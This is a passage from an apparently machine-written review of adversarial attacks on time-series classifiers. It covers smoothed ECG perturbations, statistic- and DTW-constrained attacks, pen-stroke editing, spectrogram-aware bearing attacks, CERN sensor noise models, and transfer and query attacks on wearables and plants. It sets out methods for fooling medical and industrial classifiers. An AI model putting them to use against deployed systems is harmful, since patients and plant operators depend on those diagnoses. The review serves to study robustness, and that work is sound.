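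Smoothing an ordinary PGD perturbation after it has been optimised would weaken it. If the raw changes alternate between +10 and −10, averaging each one equally with its two neighbours shrinks them to ±3.3. Including the smoothing in the optimisation steers the attack towards slow changes, which averaging largely preserves.

The attack made the network misclassify 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the target label was always "normal". This is the more dangerous mistake, since a missed case can lead to a stroke.

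Two clinicians, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then examined the traces. On average, they judged the original and altered traces to be in the same class in 246.5 of 250 pairs. In a second test, they had to pick out the altered trace from each of 100 pairs, and were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack. Han and colleagues call the smoothed traces indistinguishable from the originals, but guessing would give 50%, so the clinicians could sometimes tell. The test was stricter than practice, though, because a doctor in a clinic has no original to compare with.

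The attack also doesn't depend on exact values. When the researchers added random noise to the altered traces and smoothed them again, the network still misclassified traces from 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. It also misclassified traces they made by joining the left half of one altered trace to the right half of another at a point where the two crossed.

### Perturbations from a trained generator

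GENADA, the 2026 attack by Baronov and colleagues, generates its perturbation with a network, but that alone doesn't make the perturbation smooth. The generator G reads a window and outputs one number per sample. During training, the perturbation is ε · tanh(G(x)), which varies continuously between −ε and ε and so lets gradients through. For the attack itself, they replace tanh with the sign function, so every sample moves by exactly ε, as in FGSM. The training objective also doesn't reward smoothness.

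With ε between 0.3 and 0.4, the share of changed labels ranged from 19% for a recurrent network on household power data to 97% for a convolutional network on food spectra. GENADA beat the ten-step gradient attack in only three of nine comparisons, even though each GENADA figure is the best of several generator designs. Its advantage is speed, because a trained generator needs one pass per window and no gradients from the target.

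Baronov and colleagues also describe a version that learns to copy perturbations precomputed by the ten-step attack. This version keeps tanh during the attack, so it can make changes of intermediate size, and it can include a penalty on large ones. They report that GENADA can leave visible artefacts and that they have left making it stealthier to future work, so the L∞ limit is the only evidence of realism.

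### Keeping a window's statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa propose limiting summary statistics instead of individual samples. Their attack, TSA-STAT, looks for a window X′ with a chosen wrong label such that, in every channel,

|Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)| ≤ εᵢ for each statistic Sᵢ.

The attack computes X′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂X², where every sample has its own coefficients. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to reduce the sum of two losses. The first is low when the network strongly prefers the wrong label. The second is the total difference in four statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (asymmetry) or kurtosis (how heavy the tails are).

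Adding the right perturbation can turn a window into any other window. A polynomial transformation therefore can't allow more adversarial examples for a single window, although Belkhouja and Doppa present a theorem that it allows more than adding a perturbation does. The polynomial is useful when an attacker applies the same coefficients to many windows, because the change then depends on each window's own values.

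The tests used small convolutional networks and nine datasets. On HAPT and WISDM, both activity datasets, the attack produced the chosen label for at least 70% of windows in most tests. It was less successful on a chlorine-concentration dataset and on simulated control charts.

The evidence for realism is the statistics themselves and two-dimensional maps in which altered windows mostly lie closer to their originals than PGD's do. The statistics are weaker evidence than they seem, because none of them depends on the order of the samples. An ECG with its samples shuffled at random would look like static, but it would have the same statistics as the original and so would pass even with every εᵢ set to zero. The root mean square is also redundant, because its square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. Belkhouja and Doppa first considered nine statistics, including autocorrelation,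 which does depend on order. They chose the final set by how well the optimisation converged, and it doesn't include autocorrelation.

Belkhouja and Doppa also offer indirect evidence from training. Networks trained on windows perturbed by FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner became less accurate on unaltered data, while training on TSA-STAT windows raised one network's accuracy on the control charts from 90% to 97%. They infer that the norm-based attacks had produced windows that no longer matched their labels. That is possible, but training on perturbations that are too large could cause the same loss of accuracy.

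### A certificate for the mean

TSA-STAT comes with a certificate, a computed limit δ on how far a window's mean can move before the label might change. The procedure is:

1. Add Gaussian noise with mean μ to the window thousands of times and count how often the network gives each label.
2. Do the same with noise of mean zero.
3. If the most frequent label differs between the two, issue no certificate.
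4. If step 1 produced the same label every time, set δ to the largest entry of μ. Otherwise compute δ from p₁ and p₂, the shares of the two most frequent labels in step 1.

The formula for step 4 is

δ² = max over α of 2/(α·s) · (−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M))

where M = (½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)) and s is the sum of all entries of the noise's covariance matrix. The reasoning is that moving the mean of the noise slightly changes the whole collection of noisy windows only slightly, so the shares of the labels can't change much either. A label with a clear lead therefore keeps it. If the two leading labels are tied, M equals p₁, the logarithm is zero and so is δ. On WISDM, 83% of test windows received a certificate, and about 28% had a δ of at least 1.

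According to Belkhouja and Doppa, the network is then guaranteed to give the same label to every window whose mean is within δ of the original's. That can't be right, because a window of walking and a window of sitting can have the same mean. Their argument supports the narrower claim that the most frequent label under random noise stays the same when the mean of that noise moves by up to δ.

The formula also appears to get the effect of noise backwards, because a larger covariance makes δ smaller. The formula is based on the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. For two Gaussians with variance σ² whose means differ by μ, the divergence is αμ²/(2σ²), so noisier windows should allow a larger shift.

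### Warping time

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two signals after stretching time so that they match as well as possible. Let X = (0, 0, 1, 0) and Z = (0, 1, 0, 0), which is the same pulse one sample earlier. Compared sample by sample, they differ by 1 in two places, so their L2 distance is 1.41. DTW instead fills in a table, where C(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i samples of X to the first j samples of Z:

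C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 1 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-right entry is the DTW distance, which is 0 here. The path of zeros leading to it matches x₁ and x₂ to z₁, the pulse x₃ to the pulse z₂, and x₄ to both z₃ and z₄.

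Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, based an attack on dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. They point out that a straight diagonal path matches each sample to the one at the same position, which gives the ordinary Euclidean comparison. DTW uses the path with the smallest total distance, so its result can't exceed that of the diagonal. A DTW limit therefore allows every perturbation that the equivalent Euclidean limit allows, including jagged ones, and also allows time warps.

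Filling in the DTW table at every step of an attack would be slow, because the work grows with the square of the window's length. Instead, the researchers pick a random path beforehand and keep the total distance along it low. The true DTW distance can't be higher than that total. The attack's loss also rewards a large Euclidean distance, which steers the search towards warps. Different random paths lead to different altered windows.

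On five public datasets, including heart recordings and racket-sport movements, the attack made a convolutional network assign any chosen label to every window. The white-box attack added the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance to its loss but did not enforce a fixed limit on it, so the 100% success rate is little evidence of how small the changes were.

Belkhouja and colleagues also found that a small total distance between matched samples didn't guarantee a believable signal. Paths near the corners of the table match a few samples to very many. In one example they show, the attacked signal no longer resembled the original, so they excluded such paths. Their evidence of realism is distances and plots.

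Whether a warp preserves the correct label depends on the task. A tennis stroke played slightly more slowly is still the same stroke. But doctors recognise atrial fibrillation partly by the irregular intervals between beats, and the interval between impacts in a damaged bearing depends on which part is damaged. A warp that changes these intervals may change the true diagnosis, even though the DTW distance stays near zero.

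### Editing pen strokes

The timing of recorded handwriting can change while its appearance hardly does. A tablet records the position of the pen tip at regular intervals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) edit this sequence but leave most of the recorded positions unchanged. Each step of their attack deletes one point and inserts another halfway between two neighbouring points, so the number of points stays the same.

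For example, suppose a pen draws a straight line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Deleting 3 and inserting a point between 0 and 1 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4. The line on the screen is identical, but the third and fourth samples have each moved by 1, a full step of the pen, which is a large change under an L∞ budget.

The attack chooses which points to edit by using the network's gradients to compute how much each moment of the stroke supports the correct label. It deletes points where the support is strongest and inserts points where it is weakest. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a maximum number of steps, though some characters needed only one edit.

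The researchers tested digits and letters from the Unipen collection, with 50 points per character, and a set of 3,755 Chinese characters. The gradient attacks had a budget of 0.1 on coordinates between −1 and 1, or 0.03 for the Chinese characters. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of the convolutional network whose gradients the attacks used.

| Attack | Digits | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
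| None | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| PGD | 12.4 | 53.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Temporal editing | 25.5 | 29.2 |

Temporal editing did less damage than Carlini–Wagner here. But it was more effective against a transformer the attacker had no access to, lowering its accuracy on digits from 98.2% to 68.8%, while PGD lowered it only to 92.0%.

Tamura and colleagues measured realism by drawing each character as a 64 × 64 image and computing its structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. For digits, temporal editing scored 0.75 and Carlini–Wagner scored 0.76, while the attacks with an L∞ budget scored between 0.52 and 0.58 because they made the strokes jitter. The researchers left a test with human readers to future work, but that test would miss changes in pen speed, which a picture doesn't show. In the example above, the pen covers half a step in one interval and two steps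 in another, so a check on pen speed might catch an edit that no reader would notice.

### Changing the spectrum

An attacker can also control which frequencies the perturbation contains. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) reports that constraining the perturbation's frequency components made attacks markedly more effective. Gaussian filtering and added noise both lowered the success rate, and noise worked especially well against high-frequency distortions. So an attacker may have a practical reason to avoid jagged perturbations, apart from how they look.

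For bearings, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*, used the spectrum for a different purpose. A spectrogram splits a signal into short overlapping pieces and shows how strong each frequency is in each piece. Their attack adds two terms to PGD's loss. One rewards a spectrogram unlike that of the original window, and the other rewards a spectrogram like that of a window from another class. Measured by the cosine similarity of the spectrograms, the added part is

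β · [1 − cos(Spec(x + δ), Spec(x)) + cos(Spec(x + δ), Spec(x*))]

where x* is a window with a different label and the last term counts only if it is positive. The weight β was 100 in several of the tests.

Kim and colleagues used 8,168 CWRU bearing windows of 2,048 samples, scaled to between −1 and 1, and an attack budget of 0.1. They trained five kinds of network, including the wide-kernel network by Zhang and colleagues. When the attack took its gradients from the wide-kernel network and combined spectrograms computed from pieces of 128 and 1,024 samples, it succeeded about 43% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 42% for the best single length. Pieces of 4 samples gave 24%. At 48,000 samples a second, a piece of 4 samples can only separate frequencies at least 12,000 hertz apart, compared with 375 hertz for 128 samples.

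In an example from Kim and colleagues, the window altered by PGD keeps the spectral pattern of a healthy bearing, while the one altered by their spectrogram-aware attack resembles a damaged inner ring. An engineer who checked the spectrogram might therefore catch PGD but agree with the fooled classifier about the spectrogram-aware attack. The bearing is still healthy, but the signal from the second attack no longer supports that label. Kim and colleagues note that the waveforms are hard to tell apart by eye. They give plots and success rates but no assessment by vibration analysts.

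### Modelling the sensors at CERN

For their crystal-alignment classifier, Fink and colleagues started from the measuring equipment. One monitor measures particle losses near the crystal, and the other measures them at the absorber into which a well-aligned crystal steers stray particles. As a motor turns the crystal into alignment, losses near the crystal usually fall and losses at the absorber show a sharp peak. The network has two convolutional layers, an average over time and three outputs. For this network, experts labelled 1,689 windows from hundreds of scans. The concern is worst-case ordinary noise, since nobody expects deliberate sabotage.

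With their limits for shared and separate noise, channel c changes at time t by

δ(t, c) = σ(c) · [0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c)]

where σ(c) is the channel's standard deviation in that window, and u and v lie between −1 and 1. The shared part u stands for fluctuations of the beam, which reach both monitors, and v stands for noise in each monitor's electronics. If the standard deviations are 5 and 0.5, the shared part can move the first channel by 0.5 and the second by 0.05 in the same direction. Measured in standard deviations, the two changes can never differ by more than 0.04. This matters because alignment shows up as one signal falling while the other rises, and the attacker can imitate that only within this narrow margin.

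When each channel could instead move independently by up to 0.12 standard deviations, robust accuracy under PGD was 66.9%, compared with 79.4% for the structured perturbation. Both attacks accounted for normalisation and padding, so the difference comes from letting the channels move independently.

### Attacks that no monitor could record

An attack that alters a window after normalisation can produce an input that no real recording could produce. Fink and colleagues prove that such inputs exist for every perturbation limit ε above zero, provided the signal isn't constant. Normalising the altered window again gives a possible input, but the network may then classify it correctly.

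Discarding impossible attacks afterwards doesn't make the test accurate either. In one software library, an attack that could change the padding left a robust accuracy of 71.6%. This rose to 91.9% after the researchers rejected the results that failed in the real system. An attack that left the padding unchanged from the start gave 83.8%, so the corrected figure overstated the network's robustness. The first attack had stopped at changes that failed in the real system and missed others that would have worked. Treating the window's mean and standard deviation as fixed caused a smaller error of the same kind, with accuracy rising from 77.7% to 86.8% after the same check.

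Their remedy is to make normalisation part of the network by adding a small layer in front of it. This layer takes u and v as inputs, so standard attack software can search over them with a single limit of 1, and everything it finds is a possible recording.

The attack's limit is a cautious upper bound on recorded noise, which ties its realism to measurements of the equipment. None of the other studies here used such measurements to make their attacks realistic. The model is still incomplete because it lets u jump freely from one moment to the next, although a real beam may fluctuate more slowly.

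### Errors that last through a scan

Operators look at how the probabilities change during a scan, so a single wrong window might not mislead them. Fink and colleagues define an adversarial sequence as a run of misclassified windows with consistently altered readings. The sequence is smooth if the three class probabilities change only slightly from one window to the next.

The demonstration of a missed alignment changed the label for windows 190 to 205 of one scan from "channeling" to "partial well", a weaker trapping effect. The probability curves stayed smooth, roughly as if someone had scaled them down, and the rest of the scan looked unchanged. The error lasts partly because neighbouring windows share almost all their readings.

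This is one example on one scan, and the researchers judged its appearance themselves. The attack also used the complete recording, whereas someone altering a live signal could change only the newest reading at each step, without knowing what comes next. It is unknown how long an attack could last under those conditions.

### Fine-tuning the CERN classifier

The researchers then continued training the network on PGD perturbations generated as it learned. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 296 test windows.

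| Shared and separate limits | Original network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4 | 86.2 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2 | 57.8 |

Fink and colleagues report an improvement of up to 18.6 percentage points, from 39.2% to 57.8%, at twice the limits they derived from real noise. At the original limits, the gain is 6.8 points, or about 20 windows. After fine-tuning, only one more unaltered window was classified correctly, so it is safer to say that fine-tuning did no harm on unaltered data than that it helped.

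Both the training and the test used PGD, and another attack might find errors that PGD missed. Fine-tuning worked better here than adversarial training from scratch. Some attacks still succeeded, and the researchers conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains challenging.

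## What can an attacker do with limited access?

Most of the attacks described so far require the target network's gradients, which an outsider rarely has. An outsider can instead compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target, or send altered windows to the target and learn from its outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls these transfer-based and query-based attacks.

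### Substitute models and queries

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, runs an ordinary gradient attack on it and passes the altered windows to the target. This works if both models have learned similar decision boundaries, so the attacker needs either data much like the target's training data or enough access to the target to label data with its predictions. An attacker who already has suitable labelled data may not need to query the target beforehand. On Tennessee Eastman, at the smallest perturbation budget, FGSM run on a copy did more than half as much damage as FGSM run directly on the target networks.

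A query attack needs no substitute, but the attacker has to reach the target many times. Scores are more useful to the attacker than bare labels. If a change lowers the score for "damaged" from 0.90 to 0.88, it has helped, even though the label is still the same. An attacker with scores can even estimate the gradient by changing one sample at a time:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)] / h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is a window with 1 at sample i and 0 elsewhere. Estimating one gradient for a bearing window of 2,048 samples would take 2,049 queries. Many attacks therefore use random search, which tries a change and keeps it if the loss rises. When the model returns only labels, an attacker can use the Boundary Attack, which *ReLATE+* (2025) lists among the black-box methods for time series. This attack starts from a misclassified input and gradually shrinks the perturbation while the label stays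 wrong.

These methods assume that the attacker can repeatedly submit variations of the same window. That is easy with an online service but hard with a watch that classifies live movement. A window of 128 samples from a three-axis accelerometer holds 384 values, so estimating one gradient takes 385 queries. At 2.56 seconds per window, that is about 16 minutes, which is long enough for the wearer to change activity.

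The owner of an online service can also monitor the stream of queries for signs of the attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) studies this kind of defence and considers attackers who mix their queries with harmless ones or spread them over several accounts.

*FEVA-ICS*, a benchmark by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues presented in June 2026, compared query attacks with transfer attacks on intrusion detectors for water treatment and distribution systems. The query attack consistently outperformed FGSM and PGD perturbations transferred from a substitute model. The detectors only classify process data as normal or malicious, so the result may not apply to classifiers with many labels.

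### Transfer between wearable sensors

Sah and Ghasemzadeh ran the most detailed test of transfer on sensor data in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), revised in 2024 as *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*. They computed perturbations on a source model that the attacker could fully access, then passed the altered windows to a target model that the attacker could only query. The source and target differed in the type of model, the people who wore the sensors, the sensor's position on the body, or the whole dataset.

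All the data came from three-axis accelerometers that took 50 samples a second, and was cut into windows of 128 samples. In the UCI dataset, 30 people wore a phone at the waist and did six activities in a laboratory. In MHEALTH, 10 people did 12 activities with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. In Daily Log, seven people went about their normal day with a phone and a watch, and chose where to wear them.

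Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled the data to between −1 and 1 and used five attacks: FGSM, BIM, BIM with momentum, the saliency-map attack and Carlini–Wagner. The budgets were 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. These are large, since 0.5 is a quarter of the range. The success rates in the revised version of the paper count only windows that the target model classified correctly before the attack.

The first test, between models, used six kinds of classifier trained on the same data, with a small neural network as the source. The table shows the percentage of windows on which BIM succeeded with a budget of 0.5. A targeted attack had to produce the label "sitting".

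| Target model | UCI, any error | UCI, "sitting" | MHEALTH, any error | MHEALTH, "sitting" | Daily Log, any error | Daily Log, "sitting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source network itself | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 89 | 92 |
| Support vector classifier | 85 | 35 | 80 | 31 | 52 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 84 | 40 | 81 | 72 | 55 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86 | 28 | 80 | 26 | 52 | 4 |
| Decision tree | 86 | 25 | 85 | 19 | 80 | 6 |
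| Random forest | 90 | 42 | 86 | 5 | 55 | 4 |

Untargeted attacks transferred well even to models that work quite differently from a neural network. Targeted attacks were much less reliable because the attacked model has to make one particular mistake. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspect that transfer was weaker on Daily Log because its recordings are noisier, which leads different models to learn different rules.

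The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the source network on every UCI window, but its perturbations fooled the support vector classifier on only 8%. This is probably because the attack keeps its changes small, so the altered window lands just across the source network's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may be slightly further away.

These classifiers took 45 summary features of each window as input, and the attacks changed those features directly. A real attacker changes the signal and can't set all 45 features independently. There is also no comparison with random perturbations of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the damage at a budget of 0.5 depends on the direction of the attack.

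In the other three tests, the source and target models were convolutional networks with the same design, and the attacks changed the signal itself. To test transfer between users, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained the source on about half the people in each dataset and the target on the rest. Untargeted attacks transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log, while targeted attacks failed on all three datasets.

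Results varied much more when attacks were transferred between body positions. Untargeted attacks computed on the chest model succeeded on at most 40% of windows when passed to the ankle model, and targeted attacks almost never worked. From wrist to chest, untargeted success reached more than 90% and targeted success reached 80%, the highest targeted rate in the study. From ankle to wrist, the best untargeted attack succeeded on 98% of windows, but targeted attacks never succeeded.

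Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together on the body. The targeted results fit this conclusion, but the 98% transfer rate from ankle to wrist does not. The 80% targeted transfer rate from wrist to chest may also have a simpler cause. If the chest model tends to label strongly distorted windows as "sitting", almost any large perturbation would count as a targeted success.

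**Between datasets.** Transfer was weakest here. The table shows the percentage of windows on which untargeted BIM succeeded.

| Budget ε | UCI model (source) | MHEALTH model (target) | Daily Log model (source) | UCI model (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.9 | 0.2 | 91.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 96.9 | 0.6 | 99.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 97.9 | 8.0 | 99.5 | 33.4 |
| 0.9 | 97.9 | 25.8 | 99.5 | 55.1 |

Targeted attacks built on the UCI model never succeeded against the MHEALTH model, and those built on the Daily Log model fooled the UCI model on at most 12% of windows. FGSM often transferred better than BIM, although it did less damage to the source model. At the largest perturbation budget, FGSM fooled the UCI model on 83% of windows, compared with 55% for BIM. BIM's extra steps may fit the perturbation to details of the source model that the target model doesn't share.

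### When distribution shift weakens an attack

Three of the four tests measured how well an attack works under a distribution shift, namely a new group of users, a new body position or a new dataset. At a budget of 0.1, BIM's success rate fell from 87% on the UCI model to 0.2% on the MHEALTH model. An attack may therefore almost always fail if the attacker prepares the perturbation on data that differs from the target model's.

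Distribution shift doesn't make the target model itself harder to attack, since someone with access to the MHEALTH model could compute a new perturbation on it. The target may also misclassify data before anyone attacks. For example, the chest model labelled only 24% of unaltered wrist windows correctly, so even a perfect attack could add at most 24 errors per 100 windows to the existing 76.

That figure also shows a limit of the design. Sah and Ghasemzadeh altered windows from the source's sensor and passed them to the target, so the chest model had to classify wrist movements. An attacker targeting a real chest sensor would have to alter the chest signal, perhaps with a perturbation prepared on a wrist model, but the study doesn't test this.

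Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that attacks transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar features, including fragile ones that a small perturbation can disturb. They support this by reporting that targeted attacks worked better on models that were more accurate on the source's unaltered data. But the MHEALTH model for one group of users was 81% accurate on the other group, and targeted attacks between the two groups failed. The chest model was only 24% accurate on wrist data, yet targeted attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time. Shared features may well matter, but accuracy on unaltered data is a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer.

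### Changing only part of the input

An attacker may control only some of the measurements. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) let a black-box attacker change a single process variable, chosen with the help of a Jacobian matrix, a table of how strongly outputs respond to each input. The attack was designed to keep the altered sample from standing out when an engineer plots the data in a few dimensions. They tested several classifiers on the Tennessee Eastman Process and on Steel Plates, a dataset of measurements from faulty plates.

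Zhuo and colleagues report that an attack changing a single variable was nearly as successful on Tennessee Eastman as the strongest gradient attack with full access, which could change every variable, and more successful on Steel Plates. The change could still be large, since limiting the number of variables doesn't limit how far that variable may move, and a large jump in one temperature could set off an ordinary alarm. They also report that training on samples altered this way protected the classifiers against this attack and made them more accurate.

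In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) gave the attacker one of three wearable devices. They used the full 23-channel MHEALTH recordings. The attacker could read and change the nine channels from the ankle but could not access those from the chest and wrist. The target was a recurrent network that classified 10-second windows. It was trained on data from eight people, and the attack targeted data from the other two.

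A second network generated the perturbation from the ankle readings alone, with a budget of 0.3. To train it, the attacker needed to know how the target would respond to all 23 channels, so Kurniawan and colleagues tried three levels of knowledge:

1. With the true chest and wrist readings available during training, the attack produced the chosen label more than half the time for every pair of activities. It always succeeded in making raised arms look like bending knees, and did much worse at making jogging look like running.
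2. When the attacker had to estimate the missing readings with a model trained on five other people, success fell.
3. With only three people to learn from, the estimates were worse and success fell further. Raised arms still often passed for walking, but most attempts to make them look like jogging failed.

The ankle readings had the most influence on the label "walking", so the attacker could produce that label without knowing much about the other sensors. The ankle was probably a favourable choice, and an attacker who controlled the chest device might have achieved less. A classifier that used only the ankle device recognised between 88% and 99% of windows of each activity, while one that used only the chest device recognised about half of the standing and sitting windows.

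Kurniawan and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the target model in full. They also suggested that a system could detect this kind of attack by checking for contradictions between sensors, such as ankle data that indicate walking while the chest and wrist data indicate standing with raised arms.

### Distorting the frequencies of a bearing signal

In *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used knowledge about bearings to try to make attacks on machine-vibration classifiers transfer better. Each type of bearing damage has a typical frequency spectrum, which is the same whatever model classifies it. A perturbation that changes this spectrum should therefore depend less on the details of the substitute model.

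Their attack first averages the spectra of all windows in each class. It then runs PGD on a substitute network with an extra term in the loss:

β · max(‖F − φ(true)‖² − ‖F − φ(other)‖² + ξ, 0)

Here F is the spectrum of the altered window, φ(true) and φ(other) are the average spectra of its real class and another class, ξ is a margin, and β sets the weight of the term. Raising this value moves the spectrum away from the real class and towards the other. In one example, a window from a bearing with a damaged inner ring gained strength near 4,200 and 8,400 hertz, where healthy bearings have their peaks.

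Lee and colleagues trained six networks on the CWRU recordings and six on recordings from their own rig at Dongguk University, where vibration from neighbouring bearings mixes with the signal. Each network served in turn as the substitute for attacks on the other five, giving 30 pairs per dataset. Windows had 2,048 samples scaled to between −1 and 1, and the budget was 0.1. The researchers measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's windows that the network classifies correctly with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The next table gives the average F1 score over all 30 pairs, in per cent. A lower score means a more damaging attack.

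| Dataset and aim | PGD | Frequency distortion |
|---|---|---|
| CWRU, random wrong class | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| CWRU, chosen class | 90.5 | 77.5 |
| Dongguk, random wrong class | 59.2 | 59.0 |
| Dongguk, chosen class | 74.2 | 57.4 |

The paper reports drops about 13 and 19 percentage points larger than existing attacks cause on the two datasets. The advantage over PGD alone is clear when the attacker wants a particular label. When any wrong label will do, the advantage is small on CWRU and practically zero on the Dongguk data.

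The choice of substitute network often mattered more than the extra term. On CWRU, PGD perturbations computed on a recurrent network with LSTM units and aimed at a random class reduced the F1 score of a similar network with GRU units to 9%. The wide-kernel network of Zhang and colleagues still scored 96% under the same perturbations. An attacker who guesses the wrong architecture may therefore barely affect the target.

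The substitute and target models also learned from the same dataset, as in the easiest of the four wearable tests. Someone attacking a real factory would probably have to train the substitute on recordings from another machine. The wearable results suggest this would weaken the attack, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

### How realistic is the access?

The white-box attacks in the earlier sections need the most access. They include the attacks that made the phone-tap classifiers fail almost completely and the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on Tennessee Eastman. Lee and colleagues point out that most fault-diagnosis models run on private servers, where an attacker can't easily reach the gradients. Ghosh and colleagues argue that outsiders rarely have full knowledge of a real plant's model and of how the software prepares the data.

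Kurniawan and colleagues note that an attacker can download the model if the operator uses a public one, and may be able to reconstruct a private one from its outputs.

A black-box attacker does not need the model's parameters but still has to change the data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's attacker can rewrite every reading in a window, and Lee and colleagues' attacker can set all 2,048 samples. In a plant, the attacker would have to control a sensor or its connection to the rest of the system. Ghosh and colleagues assume the attacker can change sensor readings but cannot control pumps and valves. They also require the altered readings to stay within valid ranges and change consistently over time.

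An attacker without access to the data might try to interfere with the sensor itself. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on sensors that respond to sound, light or electromagnetic interference they were not designed to measure. It rates the published attacks by the knowledge they require, their range, and the cost and size of the equipment. Many attacks with sound or electromagnetic interference worked only at short range or needed bulky, expensive equipment. Xiao and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attacker, which can make attacks look more practical than they are.

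Physical interference is usually much less precise than editing a file. The digital attacks choose a value for each sample, whereas Xiao and colleagues note that the complicated relation between a sensor's output and a network's answer makes it hard to produce a chosen result by physical means. Ordinary safeguards help too, but none is complete:

- A control system that compares readings with what it expects can notice a false one. If it doesn't, it may correct an error that never existed and so cause a real one.
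- Several sensors can check one another, unless the attacker reaches the one that the system trusts most at that moment.
- A neural network may ignore crude interference, but an attacker who knows its weaknesses can design the interference around them.

Even a successful attack on the classifier may not achieve what the attacker wants. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, work in progress, November 2026) studies machines in which several models and controllers act together. In its example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to stop makes it detect an obstacle that isn't there, but the car may drive around it. Similarly, a misclassified vibration window could have no consequence if maintenance staff wait for several warnings before they act. The success rates in this section don't measure whether a misclassification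 has any consequence.

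## How much accuracy is lost when conditions change?

A classifier can lose most of its accuracy when conditions change, even without an attack. How much it loses depends on what changed and how the signal is preprocessed. For example, a heavier motor load may not affect a bearing classifier's accuracy, but a slower shaft can reduce it to chance.

### Why a change of speed moves the fault peaks

When a ball in a bearing rolls over a damaged spot, the impact makes the bearing and its housing ring briefly at a high frequency. Engineers often examine the vibration's envelope, a curve that tracks its strength and has one bump per impact. Regular impacts produce a peak in the envelope's spectrum at the number of impacts per second.

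That number depends on the bearing's geometry and on how fast the shaft turns. Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026), in *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?*, give the figures for the bearings recorded at Paderborn University. Damage to the outer ring causes 3.05 impacts per turn of the shaft, and damage to the inner ring causes 4.95. The shaft turns 25 times a second at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and 15 times a second at 900 rpm, which puts the peaks here:

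| Damaged part | Impacts per turn | Peak at 1,500 rpm | Peak at 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer ring | 3.05 | 76 Hz | 46 Hz |
| Inner ring | 4.95 | 124 Hz | 74 Hz |

A network trained only at 1,500 rpm can learn to associate a peak near 76 hertz with outer-ring damage and one near 124 hertz with inner-ring damage. At 900 rpm, both peaks move. The inner-ring peak is now at 74 hertz, close to where the outer-ring peak used to be, so the network might mistake inner-ring damage for outer-ring damage.

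Dividing each frequency by the number of shaft turns per second gives a value, called an order, that does not change with shaft speed. For the outer ring, 76.25/25 and 45.75/15 both give 3.05. Order tracking applies the same idea to the signal itself by resampling it at equal steps of shaft angle instead of equal steps of time.

A simpler method is to make every window span the same number of turns. Wheat, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions*, calculate the window length as

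N = round(fₛ · d / fₒ)

where fₛ is the number of samples per second, fₒ the number of turns per second and d the number of turns per window. With 2,000 samples per second and 15 turns, the window has 1,200 samples at 1,500 rpm and 2,000 samples at 900 rpm. Outer-ring damage causes 15 × 3.05 = 45.75 impacts in either window, so its peak appears at the same position in both spectra.

### Speed, torque and force

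Nagaswetha and Pathak trained two networks, a convolutional network and a Fourier neural operator, to tell healthy bearings from those with outer-ring or inner-ring damage. The Fourier neural operator does most of its computation on the signal's spectrum. For each kind of bearing, the researchers trained the networks on two bearings and tested them on a third. The training recordings were made at 1,500 rpm, and the test recordings differed from them in speed, torque or the sideways force on the bearing.

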